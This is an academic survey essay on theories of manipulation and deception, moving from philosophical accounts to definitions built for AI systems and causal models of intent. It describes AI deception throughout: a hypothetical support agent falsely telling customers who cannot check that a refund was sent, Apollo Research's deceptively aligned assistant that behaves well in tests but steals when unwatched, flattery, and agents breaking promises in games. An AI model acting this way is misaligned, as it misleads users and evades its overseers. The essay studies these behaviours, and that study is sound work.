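### What manipulation might be

*Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) develops a functional account further, and its preface describes an earlier plan to explain deception as a kind of manipulation. That plan was risky because philosophers share a traditional definition of deception to argue about but have nothing comparable for manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons. He could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or threaten to sulk. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

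One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. It fits none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have a more plausible version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But this leaves out a teenager who nags her parents for a phone and most people who use guilt, because they hide nothing. Extending the theory to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, since even dressing up for a job interview would count as manipulation.

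A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Deception gives people false beliefs, and on this view manipulation can also give them unwarranted fears, excessive guilt or a misplaced focus of attention. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who turns Othello against his wife with a planted handkerchief and hints. Nagging is again a counterexample. So is emotional blackmail, because a man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way may be telling the truth about what he will do.

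Trickery theorists also disagree about how to judge whether a belief or feeling is faulty. In his early work, Robert Noggle judges it by the influencer's own view. Anne Barnhill tests this account against an advertisement that President Trump's team ran during the 2018 congressional elections. It showed a caravan of Central American migrants together with a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. If its makers sincerely thought that the fear it provoked was appropriate, the advertisement was not manipulative on Noggle's account. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, but people who disagree about how much fear is appropriate will then disagree about what counts as manipulation.

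A third view holds that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, which easily explains nagging and emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he agrees because he finds it awkward to resist. As a complete theory, however, this view would not count Iago as manipulative when he uses trickery without pressure. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

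Michael Klenk focuses on the influencer's attitude instead. On his account, manipulators are careless in that they choose a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. This covers both trickery and pressure, and it doesn't require any wish to lead people astray. But the interview suit is a problem for this account too. Applicants seldom worry about whether a good suit gives the panel a reason to hire them, and few people would call them manipulative for wearing one. The theory seems to need to explain when people ought to care about revealing reasons.

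Joel Rudinow combined the theories in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers many more cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things. Noggle later answered that both work by inducing mistakes. On his account, trickery produces a mistaken state of mind, and pressure produces a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful as a generalization, since someone who gives in to a nagging relative for the sake of a quiet evening may be following their better judgment.

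Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen go further and conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever fit manipulation. Ackerman lists features that go with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and interference with deliberation. None of them is sufficient by itself, and she thinks none is necessary either.

### Manipulation without intentions

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, as they do about deception. Marcia Baron finds something wrong with the apology "I am so sorry that I manipulated you. I didn't mean to", because manipulating someone seems to involve trying to get them to do something. In her view, it is enough to have this aim and be reckless about how one achieves it, and the manipulator need not be aware of the aim. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan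 doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents have that effect, and Manne thinks she is being manipulative.

Algorithms are a harder case, because they may not have even unconscious intentions. "Manipulative machines", a chapter by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, tries to explain manipulation without appealing to intentions. It starts from theories that define manipulation by its effects, for instance as influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be.

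Two counterexamples show that something can have the effects of manipulation without being manipulation. Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. Seeing a stranger who looks like his former partner makes him want a drink, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

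Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if its tendency to have the relevant influence is part of why it occurs. The mud's tendency to frighten people like Jane is no part of why it looks like a crack, so the mud fails this condition. Joan's presents meet it, since she gives them partly because such presents tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, whether or not she admits this to herself.

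In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the same team applied the condition to an invented Instagram algorithm. An engineer builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the system shows American users of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection and gun advertisements. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not intend this, so it would be wrong to say she manipulated the viewers. But the algorithm meets the condition, since it shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would have rationally chosen to.

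The fact that the algorithm selects for viewing time doesn't show that it manipulates anyone, because people can also spend a long time on a lecture that they have good reasons to watch. The videos must hold attention by getting around people's judgment, and this must help to explain why the algorithm keeps choosing them. HABIT raised a very similar difficulty, since the answer there depended on whether the false message earned its reward by being believed. In both cases, dropping intentions replaces a question about the system's mind with a question about causes. This is progress, since researchers can vary what a system is rewarded for and see what changes, but the causes are still hard to establish.

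The condition is also only necessary, not sufficient, and Pepp and colleagues don't claim that ordinary speakers already use the word this way. They doubt that there is a single ordinary concept. In the version of their proposal they find most promising, we would choose the concept of manipulation that best serves our purposes, which is close to what Carnap called explication. One purpose is to identify influences that will recur, so that someone can prevent them. Streaks of mud are too varied to be worth regulating, but an algorithm that succeeds by undermining people's judgment will keep doing it. Pepp and colleagues also see an advantage for regulators, who would not have to make legally binding findings about anyone's state of mind.

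### Doubts about the method

The many counterexamples may mean that it is a mistake to search for a definition at all. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) describe several reasons to think so in *Online manipulation*, their chapter of the volume. Classical analysis assumes that a concept is built out of simpler ones, which supply its necessary and sufficient conditions. If concepts have no such essence, there is nothing for the analysis to find. Cases of manipulation might instead be linked by family resemblance, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the overlapping similarities that can unite a group whose members share no single feature. Clear cases such as Iago's would then be central, and other cases would resemble them to varying degrees.

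If no element is common to all manipulation, researchers can still study it, just as geologists study mountains although nobody can give exact conditions for being one. But no single fact about manipulation could then explain why it is wrong whenever it is wrong, so the ethics of each variety would need separate examination.

Jongepier and Klenk also question the evidence. The method relies on "our" intuitions about cases, but these may be the intuitions of philosophers from a few rich, Western, highly educated societies. Surveys can draw on a wider range of people, but manipulation may be a partly technical concept that takes some expertise to apply. If so, it isn't clear how much weight a layperson's answer should have.

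Barnhill, in her chapter of the same volume, is more concerned with whether anyone needs a definition of manipulation than with whether one exists. Journalists, researchers and politicians regularly accuse online political campaigns of manipulation. Philosophers could perfect a definition and use it to judge each accusation, but she doubts that they will agree on one, and the judgments may not matter much anyway.

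Barnhill's example is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which contacted undecided voters about the issues each of them cared about. Suppose everything the campaign told them was true. On one theory this is not manipulation, because it improved their understanding, but on another it might be, if voters ought to reflect on a candidate's whole programme. Once we know what the campaign did and what voters need to know, it is hard to see what the label adds. Barnhill also worries that a strict definition would exclude real problems. If manipulation must be hidden, an advertisement that openly stirs up racial fear is not manipulative, and it might drop out of the discussion because a journalist wrongly called it that.

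She recommends asking which feature of an influence provoked the accusation of manipulation. The influence may have been covert or misleading, for example, or it may have exploited a weakness. She also wants philosophers to consider whole systems as well as individuals. Fake accounts that make a candidate look popular can distort an election even if no single voter has much to complain about. She warns against treating the word "manipulation" as a verdict, since some manipulation is harmless, and even wrongful manipulation may not justify a ban.

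This is good advice for ethicists, who can discuss each feature at length. It is less helpful to a regulator who must write a rule, or a researcher who wants to report how often a chatbot manipulates people. They could follow Barnhill and count covert or misleading messages instead, but "misleading" needs a definition too, and Steffi's remark about Lewis shows that people can disagree about such words. Her list of questions also draws heavily on the theories she wants to set aside, because philosophers' failed attempts to define manipulation are largely how they noticed that covertness, pressure and bad reasons can occur separately.

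Arguing from cases can also show that a position is inconsistent. Carson complained that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying, a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. Carson's own definition requires the liar to guarantee that what she says is true, and he accepts that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to bluff guarantee nothing. But the student also knows that the dean won't believe him, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Carson's definition seems to imply that the student isn't lying, although Carson had used that example to show that lies need not aim to deceive.

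An inconsistency like this gives Carson a reason to revise his definition, but it doesn't show that a correct one exists. A counterexample can only count against a definition, and someone defending the definition can always reject the intuition behind the counterexample. Two definitions may also both remain in use because they serve different purposes. A shop owner counting misinformed customers should include ERROR, while a prosecutor who has to prove fraud has good reason to leave it out.

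## Definitions of deception written for AI systems

Philosophers wrote most of the definitions above to describe deception by people, and biologists wrote theirs to describe deception by animals such as fireflies and monkeys. In the last few years, several researchers have written definitions for AI systems. Most of them try to avoid referring to what a system believes or wants, but this makes it hard to exclude honest mistakes.

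### Judging by the listener's beliefs

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception entirely by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in what Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions. These are met once she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given the question's difficulty. Similarly, a statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

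For a yes-or-no question, "further" can be measured as a difference in probability. Suppose a woman thinks a medicine is 50% likely to help her, but would think it 60% likely in semi-ideal conditions. A chatbot deceives her if it lowers her estimate to 40%. It also deceives her if it raises her estimate to 90%, because although that is the right direction, she ends up 30 points from the better estimate instead of 10. In general, if *q* is the probability she would endorse, a statement that tends to move her from *p* to *p′* is deceptive when |*p′* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that she would, on informed reflection, think worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

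Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI than people apply to each other. We tolerate a carmaker that advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, partly because we expect such omissions and can allow for them. An AI system could omit facts in the same way in messages to millions of people at once, tailoring each message to its reader and saying nothing false. His definition covers such messages whether or not the system has a mind.

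Tarsney's definition also compares the listener's beliefs with what she would endorse, not with the truth, to guard against paternalism. If deceiving people only meant leading them away from well-supported beliefs, a system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to protect their well-supported belief that vaccines are generally safe, and this wouldn't count as deception. Tarsney doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs deserve such protection.

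Tarsney deliberately keeps semi-ideal conditions modest. The listener needn't reason well or know anything unpublished, so researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude. But he concedes that this is unrealistic at scale, since testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context, so in practice a proxy would replace the measurement he describes.

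By "available" information, Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, which suits political advertising better than customer service. Nobody publishes the payment records for one customer's refund, so she might not see them even in semi-ideal conditions, and without them she might reasonably keep believing the shop. The definition needs a wider reading of "available" to cover STRATEGY, in which the agent picks exactly the customers who can't check.

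### Judging by what the system gains

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, defines the capacity to deceive rather than a type of statement. An entity has this capacity if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent someone from acquiring true ones, through behaviour that occurs because those false beliefs help it achieve its goals. Thormann explains that, for Dung, a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps explain and predict what it does, even if nothing inside the system represents the goal and steers its actions.

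Most of Dung's account concerns how systems that meet this minimal condition differ. He describes each one as a point in a space with five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skilfulness is how likely the system is to succeed in deceiving. Explicitness concerns whether it has explicit internal representations, and situational awareness is how much information it has about its circumstances. A poker program with information only about cards might bluff very well, while a chatbot with a lot of information about its situation might seldom mislead anyone. Dung defends the account mainly on the grounds that it is useful for describing and explaining such differences, which is how Carnap would have defended an explication.

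Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrow from research on animal signals. In their definition a signaller, such as an AI system, sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for limits on the receiver's rationality.
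3. The receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's own belief, whether or not it is false.

The third condition is odd, because Chen and colleagues say their definition doesn't depend on the system having anything like mental states. Checking whether two beliefs conflict requires some way of telling what both parties believe. Elsewhere in the survey they describe deception as causing false beliefs, which is a different requirement. Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally sent the guards to the right place, would meet the third condition without causing a false belief.

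The condition about gain is also open to dispute. Artiga and Paternotte argued that deception need not benefit the deceiver. It isn't obvious what benefits an AI system either, a problem Tarsney raises for an earlier definition of the same kind by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues suggested looking either at the objective the system was trained on or at objectives inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Tarsney thinks the first option is too narrow and the second brings back most of the difficulties of attributing preferences to AI.

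Chen and colleagues are more helpful on how to separate deception from hallucination, meaning content that a model makes up. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real ones has made a mistake. If the citation happens to impress the user, it is still a mistake, though a lucky one. They call it deception only if the pattern has three observable marks:

- The system becomes more likely to send the signal as the signal becomes more useful to it.
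- The signal recurs in similar contexts and grows stronger over time.
- Controlled experiments show that the signal changes what the receiver believes and does, and through this what the system gains.

An experimenter can look for all of these marks without a theory of machine belief, for instance by varying the reward for impressive citations and counting the false ones. But the marks are features of patterns across many messages, so they can't show whether one particular citation was deceptive, which is often what a complaint or lawsuit is about.

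### Beliefs that a thermostat could have

Thormann puts beliefs and desires back into the definition, in a form that requires very little of a system. He calls them g-beliefs and g-desires, short for "generalised" beliefs and desires. A system has them if its internal states meet two conditions. First, a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* must together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. Second, the two must be separable, so that changing one while keeping the other can change the behaviour. "Function" has much the same historical sense as it did for the snake that plays dead, except that a designer's intentions can also supply a function.

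Thormann's example of something too simple to qualify is a table. Its designer gave it four legs so that it would be stable and people could sit at it, so someone might say that the table g-believes that four legs are stable and g-desires that people sit there. If standing still counts as behaviour, the table may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because it couldn't remove a leg if it instead g-desired that people stay away.

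On Thormann's account, a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, though only about temperature. Suppose it reads 18°C and someone has set it to 21°C, so it turns the heating on. It would turn the heating off if the reading rose to 23°C, or if the reading stayed the same and someone lowered the target to 16°C. On this account, the thermostat g-believes that the temperature is 18°C and g-desires that it be 21°C. G-beliefs don't require a mind, so someone who denies that language models have real beliefs could still accept that they have g-beliefs.

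Thormann then defines strategic deception by rewriting the traditional definition in these terms. An entity E strategically deceives an agent A if and only if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe a false claim *p*, or prevents A from coming to g-believe that *p* is false.
2. E g-believes that *p* is false.
3. E g-desires this effect on A and g-believes that its behaviour will achieve it, and these states cause the behaviour in the way they function to.

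The first condition requires the deception to succeed, and an entity that meets only the other two has attempted strategic deception. If A is human, ordinary beliefs can replace g-beliefs. The second condition excludes honest mistakes. The third replaces intention and is the most demanding, because E needs g-beliefs about what someone else believes. A thermostat has no such g-beliefs, but a game-playing program might, if training had given it states that track which moves mislead its opponent and cause it to make those moves when they help it win. The program would then count as strategically deceptive, although it could not deceive anyone about anything outside the game.

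G-beliefs can also be systematically false. Thormann suggests that it might be useful for a chat model trained to please to g-believe that every user's ideas are brilliant. If the model told a user so, it would fail the second condition and would not be strategically deceiving anyone. That may be the right verdict, since people who believe their own flattery aren't lying. But a developer could then get a low deception score by training a model to g-believe convenient falsehoods.

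### Honest mistakes

Artiga and Paternotte coined the term "error condition" for the requirement that deception be distinct from error. Thormann takes it to mean that a definition of deception should exclude most typical errors, and he argues that Tarsney's and Dung's definitions both fail this test if used as general definitions of deception.

In Thormann's human example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on a Monday she tells John to hurry or they will be late for their Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing what day it is. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. She has plainly made a mistake, not deceived him. But she has moved John away from what he would believe if he saw the correct date, as Tarsney's definition requires. She showed him the phone to stop him mocking her, and his false belief serves that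 goal, so Thormann thinks her behaviour fits Dung's condition too.

His AI example concerns a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist in Unicode, the standard that lists the characters and emoji computers share. People in several internet forums have said that it does. Suppose a model trained on those discussions represents the emoji's existence as a fact, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. A user asks about the emoji, and the model convinces her that it exists by saying so and linking to a forum post. This counts as deception under Tarsney's definition, even though the model has only told her what it g-believes. It also counts under Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users and supplies sources because convincing users serves that goal.

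Dung would not have to defend that result. As Thormann acknowledges, Dung explicitly agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to deception than whether its behaviour serves a goal. Whether this applies to g-beliefs depends on how closely they resemble beliefs. If they are similar enough, Dung's concession covers nearly every AI system, since even a thermostat has g-beliefs; otherwise, it may cover none of today's systems.

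Dung's condition could perhaps be tightened instead, to count a statement as deceptive only if the speaker would make it whatever the evidence. This would still cover a con artist's story, but it would exclude Mary's statement, since she would have agreed that it was Monday if her phone had said so. It would probably also exclude the case of the model with the forum post. Applying the condition, however, would require finding out what a system treats as evidence and how it responds to that evidence, which is most of what is needed to find out what it g-believes.

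*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, shows that a largely behavioural definition of deception can exclude many errors. It counts an agent as deceptive if it tells the user something materially misleading about the task, its own actions or the outcome, judged against a record of what happened. An agent that relies on a corrupted tool result isn't deceptive if it had no reason to recognise the corruption. This test depends on the evidence the agent had rather than what it believed, much as a court can decide whether a driver should have seen a red light without deciding what she was thinking. The test works well for the agent in ERROR, because the log shows what the database returned. It is harder to apply to the seahorse emoji mistake, because that comes from training text that presumably also included correct lists of emoji.

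*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a compromise, adapted from a formal definition by Francis Ward and colleagues. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood as true and does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. "Accepting" a claim means acting as though it were true, so the test doesn't depend on beliefs. Mary hurried to the seminar herself, so by analogy she isn't deceptive. A support agent is deceptive if it tells a customer that her refund has been sent but keeps the refund in its queue of pending payments. The definition is very close to Thormann's second condition, because g-beliefs are also states that guide behaviour. It has no equivalent of his third condition, so it would also classify an algorithm as deceptive if it acts on the truth and misleads people only as a side effect.

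Tarsney can also answer the objection by saying that his practical concern is with effects. He writes that a system able to persuade people to buy a harmful product or support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but argues that strategic deception is a better sign of the ability to persuade. A system that keeps track of what its listener already believes and what evidence she can get can adapt its approach to each person. A system that only produces misleading reflexes or random falsehoods can't, and if it could, that would suggest that it had the relevant g-beliefs after all.

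Tarsney had already allowed for this possibility. He notes that once we have settled which functional states count as an intention to deceive, it is an empirical question whether systems in those states have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances. Thormann's argument makes it plausible that they do, but it concerns skill more than total harm. A clumsy false message may do more damage than a well-aimed one if it reaches far more people.

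What happens inside a system also matters because it affects what would stop the deception. Berger and Dung discuss a model that is told it is a secret agent with a reason to deceive the president, and that then addresses its user as "Mr. President". If the model is only role-playing, the user can probably end the deception by stepping out of the story. This is less likely to work on a system that deceives in pursuit of its own goals. Berger and Thormann are the same person, so the two main parties to this dispute are also co-authors.

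### Strategic deception and deceptive alignment

Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour often use "strategic deception" in roughly Thormann's sense, though they define it more loosely. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defined it as a systematic attempt to give a person or another AI system a false belief in order to achieve something. Apollo chose "in order to" over "intentionally" because it thought the two were nearly identical in theory but the first was much easier to determine in practice. The definition covers attempts, so it applies even when nobody believes the system.

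Unlike Thormann, Apollo Research did not require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. Its reason was that we may still call it deception when someone presents a claim as true while thinking it is only probably false. This seems right, and it is a problem for Thormann's second condition unless g-beliefs can come in degrees.

Apollo Research treated strategic deception as a matter of degree, with more consistent and better-planned deception counting as more strategic. It excluded the incoherent lies that a pathological liar tells many people about different things. It also excluded sycophancy merely left over from the training data, unless there is evidence that the model flatters people to further some goal. Thormann also excludes what other researchers call conditioned deception, such as when an opossum feigns death out of fear without trying to make a predator believe anything.

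The organisation kept "deceptive alignment" as a separate term. It calls an AI system aligned if the system's goals match those its designers intended or would endorse, and deceptively aligned if the system has other goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. One of its examples is a personal assistant that behaves perfectly in tests but has acquired a goal of accumulating resources, and steals from users when they aren't looking. Another is a class of students who act as though they care about the subject until they have passed the exam. If a model stops deceiving when someone edits its instructions to tell it to be honest, it has shown deceptively aligned behaviour but is not itself deceptively aligned.

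The distinction between strategic deception and deceptive alignment matters because a model can deceive strategically while doing exactly what its designers want. If the designers secretly instruct it to lie to customers to increase their profits, it is not deceptively aligned. The remedy is to deal with the company rather than search the model for hidden goals.

### The refund case under each definition

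The table below applies each definition to the message "Your refund has been sent." It treats payment records as available information under Tarsney's definition. Dung wrote his condition for whole systems, but the table applies it to this single message.

| Definition | ERROR | HABIT | ROLE | STRATEGY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | Probably not | If being believed earned the reward | Unclear | Yes |
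| Chen and colleagues | No | If being believed earned the reward | Unclear | Yes |
| Thormann | No | No | Not if the agent only recites the line | Probably |
| Apollo Research | No | No, without evidence of a goal | If the operator told it to mislead | Yes |

ROLE is difficult for the definitions of Dung and of Chen and colleagues because the false belief benefits the operator. Saying that the agent has the goal of following its script doesn't solve this, because reciting the line achieves that goal whether or not the customer believes it.

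Thormann's verdict on STRATEGY depends on why the agent chooses customers who can't check. It may have g-beliefs about what they can find out, or training may have taught it to respond to some feature that such customers share. An investigator could test this with an unfamiliar case, such as a customer who has no access to her account but mentions that she is about to phone her bank. If the agent then stops claiming that the refund was sent, it is more likely to be keeping track of what she can learn.

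### One concept or several tools

Much of the disagreement between these definitions comes from their different purposes. Tarsney wants a standard for what AI systems say to the public, Dung wants to compare systems, and Thormann wants to tell researchers which internal states to look for. Thormann says his examples don't show that the other two accounts fail, because neither was offered as a definition of strategic deception. Similarly, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* calls Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

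Including mistakes is even an advantage for Tarsney's purpose. One of his examples is a model that invents a slanderous claim about a real person when no human meant to deceive anybody. The victim needs protection whether or not the model believed the claim. Thormann's cases count mainly against the word "deceptive", and Tarsney already uses "misleading" as his general term for both deception and manipulation. If he used only that word, little of the objection would remain.

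People would still disagree about which systems are dangerous, but evidence could settle that disagreement. The choice of definition also affects what developers do next. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration for hallucinations, but adversarial testing and governance measures for deception. A team that used Tarsney's definition to choose between those remedies would sometimes look for scheming when it should have corrected a factual error, such as one about emoji.

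The definitions may also produce very different counts of deception. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which AI agents made public promises and often broke them. A language model read the agents' reasoning in 20,428 cases that the study classed as lies, and rated how aware each agent seemed to be of deceiving anyone. For most models, the majority of lies got low ratings, and how often a model lied was a poor guide to how aware it seemed. A definition like Thormann's might exclude most of these cases, while one based on effects could include them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, scored models separately for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention, and found that the two scores tended to rise together.

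The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither measured g-desires. An agent can plan to mislead someone without mentioning the plan in its written reasoning, and a score labelled "intention" may not measure anything Thormann would count as an intention.

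## Formal models of intent and deception

Saying that an agent misled someone "in order to" achieve something is a claim about why it acted. Apollo Research adapted its definition of strategic deception partly from work by Francis Ward and colleagues, who have tried to turn such claims into calculations. The underlying idea is that an agent acting for the sake of some effect should no longer choose the action if the effect is going to happen anyway. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were certain to grow regardless.

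Checking this requires a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. In the refund case, the agent's message affects whether the customer believes that her refund has been sent, and her belief affects whether she ends the chat. Other influences, such as how suspicious she is by nature, come from outside the model. Such a model is useful because we can replace one equation and leave the rest unchanged, which researchers call an intervention. If we set the customer's belief to "sent", the message no longer affects it, but her belief still affects whether she ends the chat.

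### Testing for intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added two things to the causal model. Probabilities represent what the agent is unsure about, and a utility function gives a number to how much it values each outcome. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility (EU). To find out whether it acted in order to affect something, they hold that thing at the value the chosen action would give it, and then look at the alternatives. The agent intended the effect if some alternative has become at least as good:

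EU(chosen action) ≤ EU(best alternative, with the effect held at the value the chosen action gives it)

People often have more than one aim, so the test also has to work for sets of effects. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his reason only when both deaths are certain, so the test holds them fixed together and counts both as intended. It also uses the smallest set of effects that, when held fixed, makes an alternative as good as planting the bomb, which excludes side effects. If Louis cares only about Rufus, Sibella's death isn't needed, so he doesn't intend it.

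Suppose the agent in the refund case gains 1 if the customer ends the chat and loses 0.2 for making a false statement. In STRATEGY, the customer ends the chat only if she believes that the refund has been sent. In HABIT, the agent gains the 1 for using the reassuring wording, whatever the customer believes.

| | "Sent" | "Not sent" | "Not sent", with her belief held as if the agent had said "sent" |
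|---|---|---|---|
| STRATEGY | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| HABIT | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In STRATEGY, if the customer were going to believe the claim anyway, the agent would do better to tell the truth and avoid the penalty, so it intended the false belief. In HABIT, telling the truth would still earn nothing and the agent would keep saying "sent", so the false belief is a side effect.

It is hard to imagine a customer reading "not sent" and concluding that the refund has been sent, so it may be more natural to ask what the agent would do if the lie couldn't work. This means holding the customer's belief fixed at what "not sent" would lead her to believe. In STRATEGY, "sent" then scores −0.2 against 0 for "not sent", so the preference flips again. In HABIT, "sent" still scores 0.8 against 0. Both ways of asking give the same answer here because the gain and the penalty add up, but they could disagree if one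 effect changed the value of another.

### Which outcome, and in which circumstances

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but she doesn't intend the death that may result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by adding that an agent intends the best of the outcomes it thinks possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rule goes wrong in two ways, using the example of a recommendation algorithm that tries to maximise viewing time. Its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm. The rule implies that the algorithm intends the viewing time that accrues while the user is asleep, which it can't influence. It also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the viewing time it gets by showing addictive videos, although that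 is why it shows them.

Ward and colleagues instead attach intention to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed in the circumstances where the agent's action produces it. The sets of outcomes and circumstances must again be as small as possible. This excludes the sleeping user, because she would have "watched" whatever the algorithm showed her. Similarly, if a customer closes the chat because her train has arrived, and would have done so whatever the support agent wrote, the agent gains from this but doesn't intend it.

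They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path from its decision to that outcome, and from there to something the agent values. Checking for such a path is quick and requires no numbers. STRATEGY has one, from the message to the customer's belief, to the end of the chat, to the reward. In HABIT, the reward depends directly on the wording and no path leads to it from the customer's belief, so the agent can't intend the false belief. This may be the most practical part of the theory because developers usually know what they rewarded, although a trained agent can end up pursuing something else.

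### Adding belief to get deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, had already built a definition of deception on an earlier version of the test. A structural causal game is a causal model with several decision-makers, each with its own utility. In such a game, a speaker deceives a target about a claim if:

1. The speaker intends to bring about the target's decision.
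2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The speaker does not believe the claim.

This definition resembles the traditional philosophical one, except that "believes" has a behavioural meaning. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. Philosophers distinguish this kind of acceptance from belief, but Ward, Toni and Belardinelli argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour.

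Their main example is a war game. A general is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only he knows which. He gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 more for doing what suits his type, which is defending if he is strong and retreating if he is weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak general, so it attacks if he retreats and holds back if he defends. A weak general gets 1 point if he retreats and 2 if he defends. He could retreat and get 3 if the enemy were never going to attack, so his reason for defending is to prevent an attack.

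The enemy acts as it would if it knew that the general was strong, and it would attack if it knew that he was weak. It therefore believes that he is strong. The general defends either way, so his behaviour doesn't depend on whether he is strong and, on this account, he doesn't believe that he is. A weak general who defends has deceived the enemy.

The general knows he is weak, so it is a little odd to say only that he "doesn't believe" he is strong. The behavioural test can't distinguish someone who believes a claim is false from someone who has no view on it. Carson and Shiffrin's looser definition of lying also covers both, which may be an advantage when applying it to chatbots.

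The definition works well on the refund case. In ERROR, the agent repeats what the database shows and would have said something else had the database been correct, so it believes the claim and isn't deceiving anyone. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli exclude a mistaken tennis umpire for the same reason. In HABIT, the agent sends the message whatever the records show, so it doesn't believe the claim, but it isn't trying to bring about any decision by the customer. The same is true of the agent in ROLE if it only follows its script, though the operator who wrote the script may meet all three conditions. The agent in STRATEGY meets all three, since it would tell the truth if the customer were going to leave anyway.

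The definition has a gap, however, because its intention condition concerns the target's decision and not her belief. Suppose a shop assistant offers a customer a discount to get her to buy an umbrella. She wrongly believes that it is about to rain and wouldn't buy the umbrella otherwise. The assistant knows nothing about the weather and offers everyone the same discount. He intends her to buy the umbrella, and she believes something false that he doesn't believe, but he hasn't deceived her. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli explain the belief condition by saying that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", which would exclude this case if the speaker must do the causing, but their formal statement doesn't include that requirement.

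### Trying the test on real systems

These calculations require the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can look up directly for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version of their test of intent, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this version matches the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain.

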